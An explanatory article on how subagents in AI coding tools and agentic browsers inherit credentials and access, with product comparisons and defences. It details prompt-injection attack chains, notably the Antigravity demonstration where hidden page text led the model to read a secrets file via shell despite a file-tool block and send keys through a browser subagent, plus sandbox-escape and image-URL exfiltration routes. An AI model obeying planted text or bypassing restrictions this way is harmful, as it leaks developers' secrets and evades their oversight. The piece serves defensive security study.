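# Subagents and credential security in AI coding tools and browsers

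## Subagents, credentials and prompt injection

AI coding tools and AI browsers let a language model run commands, edit files, open web pages and fill in forms. In many of these products, a main instance of the model now starts other instances, which vendors call subagents, and gives them parts of a task. The security problem is that an instance may read a web page written by a stranger while it, or another instance it exchanges text with, can use the developer's passwords, keys and signed-in accounts. If the text on the page steers the model, the stranger gains some use of that access without breaking into the machine.

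### An ordinary task

An *agent* is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as a request to read a file, a host program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context window, the text that the model reads at one time. The model then produces its next step. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes an important change for security when a tool starts to execute actions instead of only proposing them, because a flaw can then affect the developer's machine or a build server. It describes another when the human stops approving each step and reviews only the finished result.

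Suppose a developer runs an online shop and asks a coding tool to add a new payment provider to the checkout page and check that it works. The tool searches the web for an integration guide and reads it. It edits the shop's code, installs the provider's software package and runs the automated tests. Then it opens the checkout page in a browser, makes a test purchase, and checks the provider's web dashboard, where the developer is already signed in, to see whether the payment arrived. Finally, it uploads the changes to the company's code repository for a colleague to review. Jha and colleagues list much the same permissions for current coding agents as this task requires: read and write access to repositories, shell commands, package installation and, in some deployments, cloud infrastructure and production services.

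An *agentic browser* reads web pages, clicks and types for the user, often in the browser profile where the user is signed in to other accounts. A developer might ask it to open an account with a payment provider and set up the dashboard. Some coding tools can also operate a browser. In Google's tutorial for its coding tool Antigravity, one command starts a browser subagent, which asks for permission and then attaches to Chrome. Google's *Subagents*, the manual page for its command-line tool Gemini CLI, describes a similar agent. It works from the accessibility tree, a structured description of a page's text, buttons and fields, and can also use screenshots if the user turns that on.

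Agents reach many other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a bug tracker or querying a database. It commonly holds its own credential for the service it connects to.

### What a subagent is

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts. It has its own context window and instructions, and it reports back when it has finished. The *parent agent* receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. In Gemini CLI, the parent calls a subagent as it would any other tool. It gives the subagent a task, the subagent runs its own loop of model and tool calls, and the call returns the subagent's findings. For the payment task, a parent might start one subagent to read the guide and another to test the checkout page.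 Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in March that coding agents now widely support subagents. He cited an example in which one subagent reproduces a bug in a browser, another traces the code responsible, and a third writes the fix.

The main reason to use subagents is to keep clutter out of the main conversation. *Subagents*, OpenAI's guide for its coding tool Codex, warns that test logs and exploration notes bury useful information there and that a model's performance degrades as the conversation fills up. A subagent handles this material separately and returns a summary. Subagents can also work in parallel, and a simple search can run on a smaller, cheaper model. But the whole job uses more tokens (the word fragments that models process and vendors bill for) because every subagent does its own model and tool work. *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's manual for Claude Code,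 also recommends subagents for specialised instructions and for limiting which tools each one can use.

That last use affects security, but a separate context window alone does not, because it determines only what text a model reads. What the model can do depends on its tools, operating-system account and browser profile. Two subagents with separate conversations can still open the same settings file if both can run commands under the developer's account. By default, Claude Code and Gemini CLI subagents receive most or all of the parent's tools, and Gemini CLI's browser agent keeps its cookies between sessions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shared workspace file can also serve as a covert channel between agents with different permissions. The subagent's summary also enters the parent's context, along with anything the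 author of a web page managed to get into it.

### The credentials in the session

A *credential* is anything that proves a right of access. The payment task puts several within reach of programs on the developer's machine.

| Credential | Where it sits during the task | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| API key for the payment provider, a secret string that a program sends with each request | A settings file, or an environment variable (a named value that programs pass on to the programs they start) | Read payment records or issue refunds, as far as the key's permissions go |
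| Session cookie, a string that a website gives the browser after sign-in | The browser profile | Act in the dashboard as the developer, usually with no password or second sign-in step |
| OAuth token, a string that lets one program use an account on another service | The stored settings of the coding tool or of an MCP server | Read private code, and change it if the token allows writing |
| SSH key, a file that proves identity to a remote computer | A folder in the developer's home directory | Log in to servers or upload code, unless a passphrase protects the file |
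| Cloud access key | A settings file or environment variable | Copy stored data, or start machines at the company's expense |
| Password | The browser's password store, or text that the developer typed into the chat | Sign in from anywhere, unless the site demands a second factor |

Most of these are *bearer credentials*, which work for whoever holds them, so a copy is as good as the original. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), give the example of a vault whose diamonds can be taken by anyone with a copy of the combination. A leak lasting a few seconds can give access for months, because nothing goes missing to alert the owner and the copy works until it expires or someone revokes it. In that time, a thief may also create a new credential, such as a second API key, which can keep working after the stolen one is revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder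 suggested expiry dates and usage counts to limit how long a compromised password stays useful. Even so, many credentials remain valid after their owners have stopped keeping track of them. Jha and colleagues cite work in which commercial code-completion tools reproduced thousands of credentials that programmers had written into the code used for training, at least two of them still valid.

An attacker who can steer an agent but never obtains a copy of its credentials has access only while the agent's session lasts, though that may be long enough to issue a refund.

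API keys and cookies are easy to copy by accident because they are sent inside ordinary requests, and any log, error message or tool argument that includes the request also includes them. If an agent opens a settings file containing an API key to find out why a test fails, the key enters its context window, and the model can repeat it in any later output, including a URL it asks the browser to open.

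### Indirect prompt injection

*Untrusted content* is text or images that an outsider could have written, such as web pages, bug reports, emails and the output of tools. *Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that plants instructions in untrusted content, which a model then reads and follows. The agent fetches the attacker's text while working, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types it into the prompt. In an example from The Record, a security news site, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells an automated screening system to approve the candidate. In the payment task, the attacker could be anyone who can add text to the guide's page, a comment beneath it, or the description of the software package. Jha and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with showing that such text can hijack an application even when the attacker has no access to the application's own instructions.

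The weakness arises because the host program joins the vendor's instructions, the developer's request and the text of the guide into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC author as saying that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so a complete fix may never arrive.

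Model developers do try to mark the difference by wrapping each piece of text in tags for its role, so that a web page arrives under a tool label with less authority than the user's request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) treats these tags as the intended defence and attributes its failure to how models perceive them, since a model can mistake low-privilege text for text from a higher-privilege role. The degree of this confusion predicted which attacks succeeded, both in the paper's own diagnostic attack and in standard injections against agents. The paper also cites work in which human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence routinely approached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

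If role confusion causes the attacks, training models to distinguish roles more clearly should reduce them. The NCSC is sceptical of this approach because it adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. That argument is based on how the models work, and it does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. However, the success rates of adaptive attacks are evidence against relying on role labels as a security boundary today.

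Better labels would not solve the problem the payment guide poses, because the developer wants the agent to follow the guide. Jha and colleagues observe that software documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as installation commands, so the same text can be both data and instruction. A tool that ignored every instruction on a web page could not do the job. The agent has to judge which steps belong to a genuine integration, and a hostile step can look like any other instruction to install or run something, or to send the result somewhere.

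### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If no one can guarantee that the model will judge correctly, the harm from a wrong judgment depends on what the model is able to do. The standard rule is *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. It says that every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error or accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Under this rule, the subagent that reads the payment guide could fetch web pages and return text, but it would have no shell or keys. The browser subagent would have a test account in an otherwise empty browser profile. Engineers call this technique privilege separation.

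The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler or a mail program, because nobody knows what the job requires until the user describes it, and sometimes not until the agent is halfway through. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection becomes much more complex once running programs can request changes to their own access. Products tend to deal with this by granting broad access at the start. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted lack of access to be the default, but Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely do the opposite, taking on the user's file, credential and network access at installation and then treating text from repositories and issue trackers as harmless data. Hegelich and colleagues are promoting their own protection system, and they do not claim that every product has all of these gaps.

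The broad grant is usually *ambient authority*, meaning rights that a program has just because of the account or session it runs in. When the coding tool runs a command to read a file, the operating system checks whether the developer's account may read it, but has no record of whether the instruction came from the developer or from a web page. Similarly, a browser attaches the session cookie to a request for the payment dashboard regardless of what prompted the click.

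*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler's code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff added the permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to keep them apart.

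A coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has access to the developer's files, shell and browser sessions, just as the compiler had permission over the system directory. The text of a hostile page plays the role of the file name that the user supplied, and the damage is a leaked key or a fraudulent refund instead of ruined billing records. Hegelich and colleagues draw the same parallel, in which the agent takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whatever remote text or tool description it retrieved last.

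Prompt injection differs from Hardy's case in ways that limit his remedy. Hardy's user had some authority of his own and abused one narrow input, whereas an attacker who writes a web page has no authority over the developer's machine but can try to influence every choice the agent makes after reading the page. Hardy proposed *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would use the system's reference for statistics and the user's reference for debugging output, so the debugging output could not overwrite the billing file. This works because fixed code determines which reference serves which purpose. In an agent, the model chooses after reading the attacker's text. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of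 an attack instead of waiting for a cure. Designers can still withhold rights, as Hardy proposed, because a subagent with no reference to the payment key cannot misuse the key, even if a page has misled the subagent.

### The trust boundary of a credential

Jha and colleagues describe five trust boundaries in a coding system: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tool, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider software ecosystem. At each boundary, one side relies on the integrity of what the other sends. A narrower definition is more useful for protecting secrets. The *trust boundary* of a credential separates the components allowed to use it from everything else.

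Each credential has its own boundary, and a component is inside it if it could use or copy the credential with the tools it has now. The shop's server program and the payment provider belong inside the payment key's boundary. The integration guide, its author and the subagent that reads it belong outside. The parent agent's place depends on the set-up. If the key is in a file that the agent's shell can open, the agent is in practice inside the boundary, whatever the developer intended, and so is any subagent with the same shell. If the key enters a context window and the model runs in the cloud, the model vendor's servers also receive a copy. The boundary of the dashboard's session cookie includes the browser profile and every agent that can control it. Whether a subagent is inside a boundary depends mostly on what its parent passed to it when it started.

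## What a subagent inherits from its parent

Suppose the parent agent in the payment task has a subagent read the integration guide. Some access passes at each step of the delegation, from the task message to the final report, and the developer doesn't always decide how much. Anthropic documents every step for Claude Code, so this section follows that product and notes where the others differ.

### Starting the subagent

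Claude, the model inside Claude Code, delegates to a subagent without being asked when a request matches the description in the subagent's definition, according to Anthropic. Starting a subagent does not trigger a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code's tools. The permission rules apply to each tool call the subagent makes. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, and Google's Gemini CLI also let the model delegate without an explicit request.

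In mid-2026, OpenAI documented a stricter rule under which Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode that drops this condition but still limits how many subagents run and how deeply they nest. When the model can start subagents without being asked, it also controls how many agents hold the developer's access, possibly after reading untrusted content.

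Claude writes the subagent's task message. The subagent normally starts with none of the parent's conversation, so a key that the developer pasted into the chat reaches it only if the parent copies the key into that message. The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that starts with the parent's whole conversation, including any secrets in its context window, and the same system prompt and tools. By default, Claude can start forks on its own, and a developer who does not want this has to turn them off in the settings. Anthropic offers forks partly to reduce cost, since a fork can reuse text that the model has already processed for the parent.

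### Instructions and where they come from

A subagent's standing instructions and settings come from a definition file. The developer may have written the file, or it may have come with a plugin or the project's repository, because vendors encourage teams to share definitions that way. Claude Code also adds the project's instruction files to most subagents' context when they start. If those files mention a test password, a subagent sent to read a payment guide has the password in its context before it opens the first page.

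Anthropic limits what subagent definitions written by other people can grant. In a plugin's subagent file, Claude Code ignores the fields for MCP servers, permission mode and hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session. A definition in the project's folder may contain all three, but Claude Code skips its hooks and any MCP servers it defines until the developer marks the folder as trusted. Earlier versions loaded the MCP servers without this check.

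Antigravity is stricter, according to Enola.dev, a developer's wiki. A repository cannot set any permission rules for Antigravity, because otherwise a stranger's repository could approve its own commands as soon as someone cloned it.

### Tools

Unless its definition restricts its tools, a Claude Code subagent receives the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools, minus those removed by two filters. The first removes a few tools, such as those for asking the user multiple-choice questions and ending the conversation. The second applies to subagents that run in the background, which is the default, and limits their built-in tools to a fixed set. Because that set includes tools for running shell commands, reading and writing files, fetching web pages and messaging other agents, and the second filter removes no MCP tools, the filters do little to limit a subagent's access to the payment key.

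A developer can narrow the set with a list of allowed tools (`tools`) or of forbidden ones (`disallowedTools`). Some details of these fields can leave a subagent with more than its author intended:

- Claude Code ignores a field name that it does not recognise and shows no error in the session. Since a missing `tools` field means full inheritance, a developer who misspells it gets a subagent with everything. A list in which every tool name is wrong is safer, because Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent.
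- The `memory` field gives a subagent a folder for notes that it keeps between conversations. It also switches on the tools for writing and editing files.
- Anthropic describes an example subagent with reading tools and a shell as unable to write files. Shell commands can write files too, if the permission rules let them run.

Read-only settings do little to protect secrets, because an attacker only needs to read a secret to steal it. Cursor's `readonly` field blocks file edits and shell commands that change anything, and Codex offers a read-only sandbox. Both protect code from unwanted changes, but a subagent under either can still open a project settings file that contains an API key. Written instructions are even weaker. Microsoft's *Use subagents in Visual Studio Code* warns that telling a subagent not to edit does not replace restricting its tools, and advises users to check which tools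 the subagent called.

Subagents can start further subagents in some products. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation, Cursor allows two and Codex allows one by default, while Gemini CLI does not let a subagent call another. In Claude Code, a developer can list which types of subagent the main agent may start, but such a list has no effect in a subagent's own definition. A narrowly defined subagent that keeps the delegation tool could therefore start a general-purpose one, which Anthropic describes as having every tool available to subagents.

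### Permission rules

The permission mode determines which tool calls wait for the user's approval. If the main conversation in Claude Code accepts file edits automatically, uses a classifier in place of most prompts or skips prompts altogether, the subagent does the same, even if its own definition sets a stricter mode. Codex also applies choices the user makes during a session, such as turning approvals off, to new subagents whose files set stricter defaults. A developer who relaxes the rules for a batch of routine edits also relaxes them for a subagent that later reads web pages.

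When the main conversation prompts normally, the subagent uses the permission mode set in its own definition, which can be looser than the parent's. For example, the subagent may accept file edits without asking, although recent versions do not let it skip all prompts.

Permission granted to a subagent can also extend to its parent. When a background subagent needs approval, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session and names the subagent. If the developer chooses an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Claude Code does not accept a message from one agent as the user's approval of another agent's request.

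### Connections to other services

A subagent that shares a connection to an MCP server can use the server's credential without seeing it. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can refer to a server that the session already uses, and the subagent then shares the parent's connection. The definition can instead describe a server in full. Claude Code then connects to that server when the subagent starts and disconnects when the subagent finishes, and the parent never gets the server's tools.

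Cursor's subagents inherit all of the parent's MCP tools. In the 2026 forum thread *Cursor Subagent MCP Toolset Control Request*, a user asked for a way to choose each subagent's tools. According to the reply, the only way to restrict MCP tools was `readonly`, which blocked them entirely. Cursor's current manual still lists no field for choosing tools. Cursor can also run a subagent in the cloud, on a separate virtual machine. That subagent uses the MCP servers the team has configured online instead of those in the developer's session, so it may have more or less access than its parent.

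### The report that comes back

The parent receives only the final report, not the page that the subagent read or the commands that followed. Google's *Browser Subagent View* explains that Antigravity's normal conversation view hides the browser subagent's work from the user too, although the user can open a panel to watch and to confirm or deny actions. In *Google Antigravity Subagent Browser*, a business user complained that version 2.0 had removed the option of a visible browser window, which they wanted in order to monitor the agent on internal pages.

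Claude Code scans each report a subagent returns and flags text that imitates its own system messages or mentions permission settings. The parent also receives a notice in a header that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The scan does not delete anything or determine whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic advises developers not to treat it as a substitute for restricting the subagent. If the parent follows a planted instruction in the report, it acts with its own tools and permissions, which restrictions on the subagent do not limit.

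Claude Code also stores each subagent's transcript, including the results of its tool calls, in the developer's home directory for 30 days by default. If the subagent opened a settings file containing the payment key, the transcript contains the key too.

### How the products compare

The documented defaults are less complete outside Claude Code. According to Airoldi's *How to design subagent orchestrations*, VS Code subagents inherit the main session's tools unless a custom agent has its own. His notes predate Microsoft's current manual, which explains how to choose tools for a custom agent but does not give the default for other subagents. Codex is unusual in how it handles the network. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs without network access by default, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and subagents inherit that sandbox.

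A reply in the forum thread *Antigravity sub agents* says Antigravity has one subagent for web work and another for terminal commands. The agent connects to Chrome through an add-on. In November 2025, Google DeepMind told users on the add-on's store page, *Antigravity Browser Extension*, to install it only in a separate Antigravity profile. By July 2026, a user had written in *Bug Report* that Antigravity's browser command asked to turn on remote debugging in their local Chrome, which lets another program control the browser. Users can list permitted addresses, and another forum post, *Browser Allow List not available*, says the option is in the browser settings.

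The table lists defaults from 2026 unless marked with another year. A dash means the vendor's subagent manual does not specify the point.

| Product | Default tools | Permissions | Network access | Browser and profile | How to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most of the parent's built-in tools and its MCP tools | The parent's mode, unless the definition sets another and the parent's mode permits it | Web tools, and whatever shell commands can reach | No built-in browser subagent; an MCP server can add a browser | `tools`, `disallowedTools`, deny rules |
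| Cursor | All of the parent's tools, including MCP tools | `readonly` is off | — | Built-in browser subagent that works through MCP tools | `readonly`, or a separate cloud machine |
| Codex | The parent's MCP servers, if the agent's file omits them | The parent's sandbox and live approval choices | Off | No built-in browser subagent; an MCP server can add a browser | Read-only sandbox; MCP settings in the agent's file |
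| Gemini CLI | All of the parent's tools, except calls to other subagents | The session's rules, plus any rules for a named subagent | Any website, unless the user lists allowed domains | Browser subagent is off; once on, it keeps its own saved profile | `tools`, policy rules, `allowedDomains`, temporary profile |
| VS Code with Copilot | The main session's tools, according to Airoldi | Prompts may appear during the subagent's work | — | — | `tools` in a custom agent's file |
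| Antigravity | Web tools for one subagent, terminal for another | Rules stay outside the repository | The browser has a list of allowed addresses | Separate Chrome profile in 2025; the user's own Chrome by one report in 2026 | List of allowed addresses |

### Access that no agent setting shows

Tool lists and permission modes are settings inside the coding tool. A subagent that runs commands under the developer's account can also reach credentials that don't appear in these settings.

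The first route is environment variables, which a program passes by default to its *child processes*, the programs it starts. Claude Code runs each shell command as a separate process. Anthropic tells developers who need a particular Python set-up to activate it before they launch Claude Code, which works because later commands inherit the variables. If the developer stored the payment key in a variable before launch, a subagent's commands can inherit it too.

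A local MCP server is also a child process, often running code that the developer downloaded from a public package registry. It may need only a token for the bug tracker but still receive the payment key. A product can pass fewer environment variables when it starts a server, so what each server receives depends on the product and its configuration.

A subagent can also find keys in project files. Claude Code's file tools need permission to read outside the working folder, but not inside it. Developers often keep keys in a project settings file and list that file in `.gitignore`, which keeps it out of the repository but does not hide it from a subagent. Claude Code's file-name search finds such files by default, while its content search skips them.

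Claude Code and Cursor can also give a subagent its own copy of the repository, called a worktree, on the same machine. This stops subagents from overwriting each other's edits. The subagent still uses the same user account and home directory as its parent, where SSH keys and cloud access files are stored. A separate virtual machine does not contain these files unless someone copies them there.

A subagent may also be able to use the developer's logins through *credential helpers*, programs that supply a stored login when another program needs it, so that the developer doesn't have to type a password for every upload. A subagent that can run Git, the usual tool for tracking and uploading code, can upload with the developer's login even though the password never enters its context. Depending on the set-up, another program under the same account may also be able to get the secret itself from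 the helper. An SSH agent, a background program unrelated to AI agents, holds a key in memory and uses it on request. A subagent that can reach it may be able to log in to a server without obtaining a copy of the key.

In the Cursor forum post *In cursor automation, the subagents don't inherit the MCP servers*, a user reported that a subagent given an ordinary task started without the MCP tools it needed. The subagent read the project's MCP configuration file and reached the servers anyway by writing scripts and shell commands. This is one user's account of what looked like a bug, and no attacker was involved. If it is accurate, lacking the MCP tools did not keep the subagent from reaching the servers, because it still had the configuration and a shell.

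A shared browser profile can also pass access from one subagent to the next. By default, Gemini CLI's browser agent uses a profile separate from the developer's everyday Chrome. If one subagent signs in to the payment dashboard on Monday, another that uses the profile on Tuesday may already be signed in. Gemini CLI can instead use a temporary profile, which it deletes after each session, or attach to a Chrome window that is already running.

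Some developers run Gemini CLI in a container, a restricted environment meant to separate it from the rest of the machine. Chrome is not available inside the container, so Gemini CLI disables the browser agent unless the user chooses the last mode and attaches it to Chrome outside. Doing this with an everyday profile gives the subagent access to the profile's signed-in accounts, which the container would otherwise have blocked. Google's example for this case restricts the agent to named domains and requires confirmation for filling in forms, whatever the approval mode. Running a script in a page or uploading a file does not require confirmation by default.

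### A research subagent that needs two tools

Suppose the developer defines a research subagent for Claude Code, with a description and an instruction to find integration guides and change nothing. It needs one tool to search the web and one to fetch pages, but the developer leaves out the `tools` field. The session has MCP connections to the code host and a customer database, the payment key is in an environment variable and a project settings file, and Git has a stored login.

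| Access | Needed for the guide | What the subagent has |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and page fetching | Yes | Both tools |
| Project files | No | Reading, writing and editing, including the settings file with the payment key |
| Shell | No | Commands under the developer's account, which can receive the environment variables |
| Code host and customer database | No | Every MCP tool that the parent has for them, backed by the servers' credentials |
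| Git login | No | Use of the login through shell commands |
| Other agents | No | Messages to them, and the ability to start more subagents |
| Project instruction files | Seldom | Their full text in its context from the start |

The permission mode affects how quickly the subagent could use what it inherits. In Claude Code's manual mode, the subagent can read the settings file without a prompt because the file is inside the project. It can also run certain read-only shell commands without a prompt, but other commands need the user's approval. If the parent's session skips prompts, the subagent skips them too, except for a few actions that Claude Code never approves automatically.

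Listing only the two web tools, which takes a single line, removes the subagent's file tools, shell and MCP tools. The environment variables remain in Claude Code's own process, but the subagent no longer has a tool that reads them. It keeps the task message and, unless the developer excludes them with another setting, the project instruction files. It can still send out data by requesting a web address that contains it, as a published attack on Antigravity did, but only data in its context. The parent keeps all its access and will read the subagent's report.

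### Why vendors choose inheritance

The main argument for inheritance is that a subagent without a tool it needs may fail partway through its task. If no user is present, there may be nobody to approve the missing step. In Codex, an action that needs new approval then fails, and the parent receives the error. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, behaves in much the same way unless the user has trusted the subagent in advance or has turned on a setting that trusts all tools, whose name begins with "dangerously". Google recommends Gemini CLI's generalist subagent, which inherits the main agent's tools, for work such as changing many files and running tests, where it would be hard to write a short list of the necessary tools in advance.

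Users notice when a subagent doesn't inherit the tools it needs. In *Automation subagents lost all inherited MCP tools since Jul 31*, a Cursor user who had delegated incident handling to subagents described a run on 3 August in which the inherited tools were missing, and reported this as a fault that contradicted the documentation. Excess access causes no such error, since the research subagent above would summarize the payment guide equally well with or without the customer database. A vendor that relies on bug reports will therefore hear more about defaults that give subagents too little access than about defaults that give them too much.

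Inheritance has drawbacks besides the security risk. The user who asked Cursor for tool lists argued that descriptions of irrelevant tools use up tokens and give the model more chances to choose the wrong one. The user offered no measurements, but Anthropic also recommends keeping some MCP servers out of the main conversation to save context. Shorter lists could improve performance on some tasks and limit the damage from an attack, but someone has to write and maintain them.

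Other products withhold some things from subagents by default. According to GitHub's *Custom agents* guide, subagents built with its kit for adding Copilot to other software do not inherit the parent's skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. OpenClaw, another agent product, always removes certain tools from subagents, and neither the parent nor ordinary permission entries can restore them. These are mostly coordination and messaging tools, so the restriction resembles Claude Code's first filter more than a defence of credentials.

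## How a secret leaves through a browser subagent

In November 2025, a week after Google released Antigravity, the security company PromptArmor showed how a web page could make the tool send a developer's cloud keys to an outsider through a browser subagent. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a demonstration, not a theft from a real user. It shows every component involved and the settings used, but gives no figure for how often the attack works.

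### The Antigravity demonstration

The developer in the demonstration wants to connect an application to a payments feature in Oracle's business software, and gives Antigravity the address of an integration guide found online. An attacker has hidden instructions in one-point type halfway through the guide. The parent agent, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads the page itself. The hidden text describes a nonexistent tool for explaining the integration, with instructions to send it code samples and credentials. Gemini treats this as part of the job. The model's judgment about which text to follow is the control that fails, and the developer could hardly have caught the mistake because type that small is practically invisible.

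Gemini then collected some code and tried to open `.env`, the project settings file that held keys for Amazon's cloud service. The developer had listed this file in `.gitignore`, and Antigravity's file tool refuses by default to open files listed there. Gemini printed the file with a terminal command instead. This worked because the restriction applied only to the file tool, and the terminal could read any file the developer's account could. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes the model's reasoning, which noted the restriction and considered that a shell command might get around it.

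An approval prompt could still have stopped the command. PromptArmor had accepted the settings that Antigravity recommends at first launch, which let the agent decide which commands a human should review. The agent was therefore deciding whether to ask for review when it was already following the attacker's instructions. Under the same setting, it ran a short script that encoded the keys and code to fit in a web address.

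The parent agent then started a browser subagent and told it to open that address. This step works only if the user has turned on Antigravity's browser tools, which PromptArmor calls one of the product's flagship features. No control stopped the parent from putting a secret in the subagent's task message.

The last control was the browser's *allowlist*, a list of sites it may open. The default list included webhook.site, a service where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. The subagent opened the page, and the keys and code appeared in the attacker's log.

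A user who was watching could have pressed stop. But Antigravity also has a screen for running several agents at once and checking on them occasionally. PromptArmor argues that most agents will therefore run unwatched.

In this attack, the parent agent read both the hostile page and the secret, and used the subagent only to send the secret out. The subagent did not need the secrets file, the shell or any other access it might have inherited, so removing that access would not have prevented the leak.

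### How a web address carries data

When a browser opens a web address, it sends nearly the whole address to the server, including the page's path and any values after a question mark. If one of those values is a key, the server's owner has the key as soon as the request arrives, even if the server replies with an error. Encryption hides the address from others on the network but not from the server.

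Any component that fetches an address chosen by the model can leak data this way, so an attacker would probably have used another one if the browser subagent had not been available. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published the same month on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated leaks through two other parts of Antigravity: a tool for reading web pages, which the agent could call without approval, and the chat window, which loads images from addresses that the model writes. The researcher says he reported both problems in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the code editor on which Google based Antigravity. PromptArmor also found three leaks that worked with the browser tools turned off, and Willison wondered whether an ordinary download command in the terminal would have worked too.

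An allowlist of sites closes this channel only if outsiders cannot receive data at any site on the list. This condition is hard to meet because many useful sites let strangers create pages, post comments or see who has visited. The entry for webhook.site failed it because that service exists to show incoming requests to whoever created the address.

### Google's response and what has changed

PromptArmor did not report the attack to Google before publishing it, because Google had already indicated that it knew about such risks. Antigravity warned new users about data exfiltration when they first opened it. A similar warning appears when a user marks a project as trusted. Mindgard, another security company, considers this warning a weak barrier because users must trust a project before they can use Antigravity's core features.

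Google also published a list of known issues for Antigravity, which according to Willison included both data exfiltration and running commands through prompt injection. Google said it was working on fixes, but did not pay rewards for reports of these problems. Embrace The Red says the list appeared after researchers had started reporting them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), republished by the AI Incident Database, another researcher describes reporting a related injection on 19 November and receiving the answer "Intended Behavior" the next day, with a link to a known issue. That answer is hard to reconcile with the promise of fixes. Google did accept some reports. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes the known-issues page as asking researchers to report cases in which the agent runs commands even though the user has turned automatic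 execution off.

Several later changes affect the steps in PromptArmor's demonstration. One is a sandbox that Google added for terminal commands. When the blogger DeepakNess described it, it was still off by default and available only on macOS. In the forum thread *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user reported that the sandbox blocked terminal access to files listed in `.gitignore`. This would have stopped Gemini from printing the secrets file, but it also stopped the user's own program from running, because developers usually list installed software packages in `.gitignore` too. The user worked around this by disabling the `.gitignore` file between commits, which also removes the protection from any secrets file listed there. The sandbox did not check `.gitignore` files in subfolders.

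By August 2026, the command-line version of Antigravity had a rule to ask the user before reading `.env` and several other files that often contain credentials. A user reported in xfox's *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission* that the agent had read `.env` without asking. A support reply said that the agent had asked every time in support's own tests, so the report remains unconfirmed.

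Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and prevents the agent from writing code outside the working folder. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that Pillar Security got around it through a file-search tool that ran before Secure Mode checked anything. As with the secrets file, the control didn't cover every route the agent could use. Pillar reported the bug to Google on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a reward. Antigravity 2.1.1 followed on 22 June. According to a support reply in Erick_Joseph's *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, its strict mode makes the agent ask before it opens certain sensitive folders.

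Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, in a copy from May 2026, describes two lists for the browser. The first is a list of dangerous sites. Google's servers check each site against it, and the browser refuses to open the site if the check is unavailable. The second is a local allowlist, which the user can fill with a default set of sites during set-up. The browser asks the user before opening any site not on the allowlist. Google's tutorial for Antigravity 2.0 adds separate lists of allowed and blocked addresses for each project.

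It is less clear whether webhook.site is still in the default set. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, updated in March 2026, says it is, and that Google does not plan to fix a related leak through the same site. Agentpedia is unofficial, so this is weak evidence of what Google ships or intends.

There is better evidence that one of the other routes stayed open. In June, Odson and Morris (2026) reported in *Faking the Pipeline* that a hostile page could make Antigravity print its environment variables and then display an image whose address contained an API key they had planted. The chat window fetched the image, which sent the key to the attacker's log. Embrace The Red had described the same route seven months earlier. Antigravity did ask for approval this time, but its prompt didn't name the command or the destination.

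### A leak as two connected paths

Blocking one exit or one way of reading a file may leave another open. A small graph makes it easier to see whether a change actually prevents a leak. Its points are the components, such as web pages, agents and outside servers, and it has two kinds of link:

- An *influence link* runs from X to Y if text from X can affect what Y does.
- A *data link* runs from X to Y if X can send information to Y.

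Many channels are both. A parent's message to a subagent, for example, gives it instructions and may also contain a key.

For a credential *c*, let *H(c)* be the set of components inside its trust boundary, including any that have received a copy. Prompt injection can leak *c* only if at least one component *h* in *H(c)* meets both of these conditions:

1. A path of influence links runs from untrusted content to *h*.
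2. A path of data links runs from *h* to an outsider.

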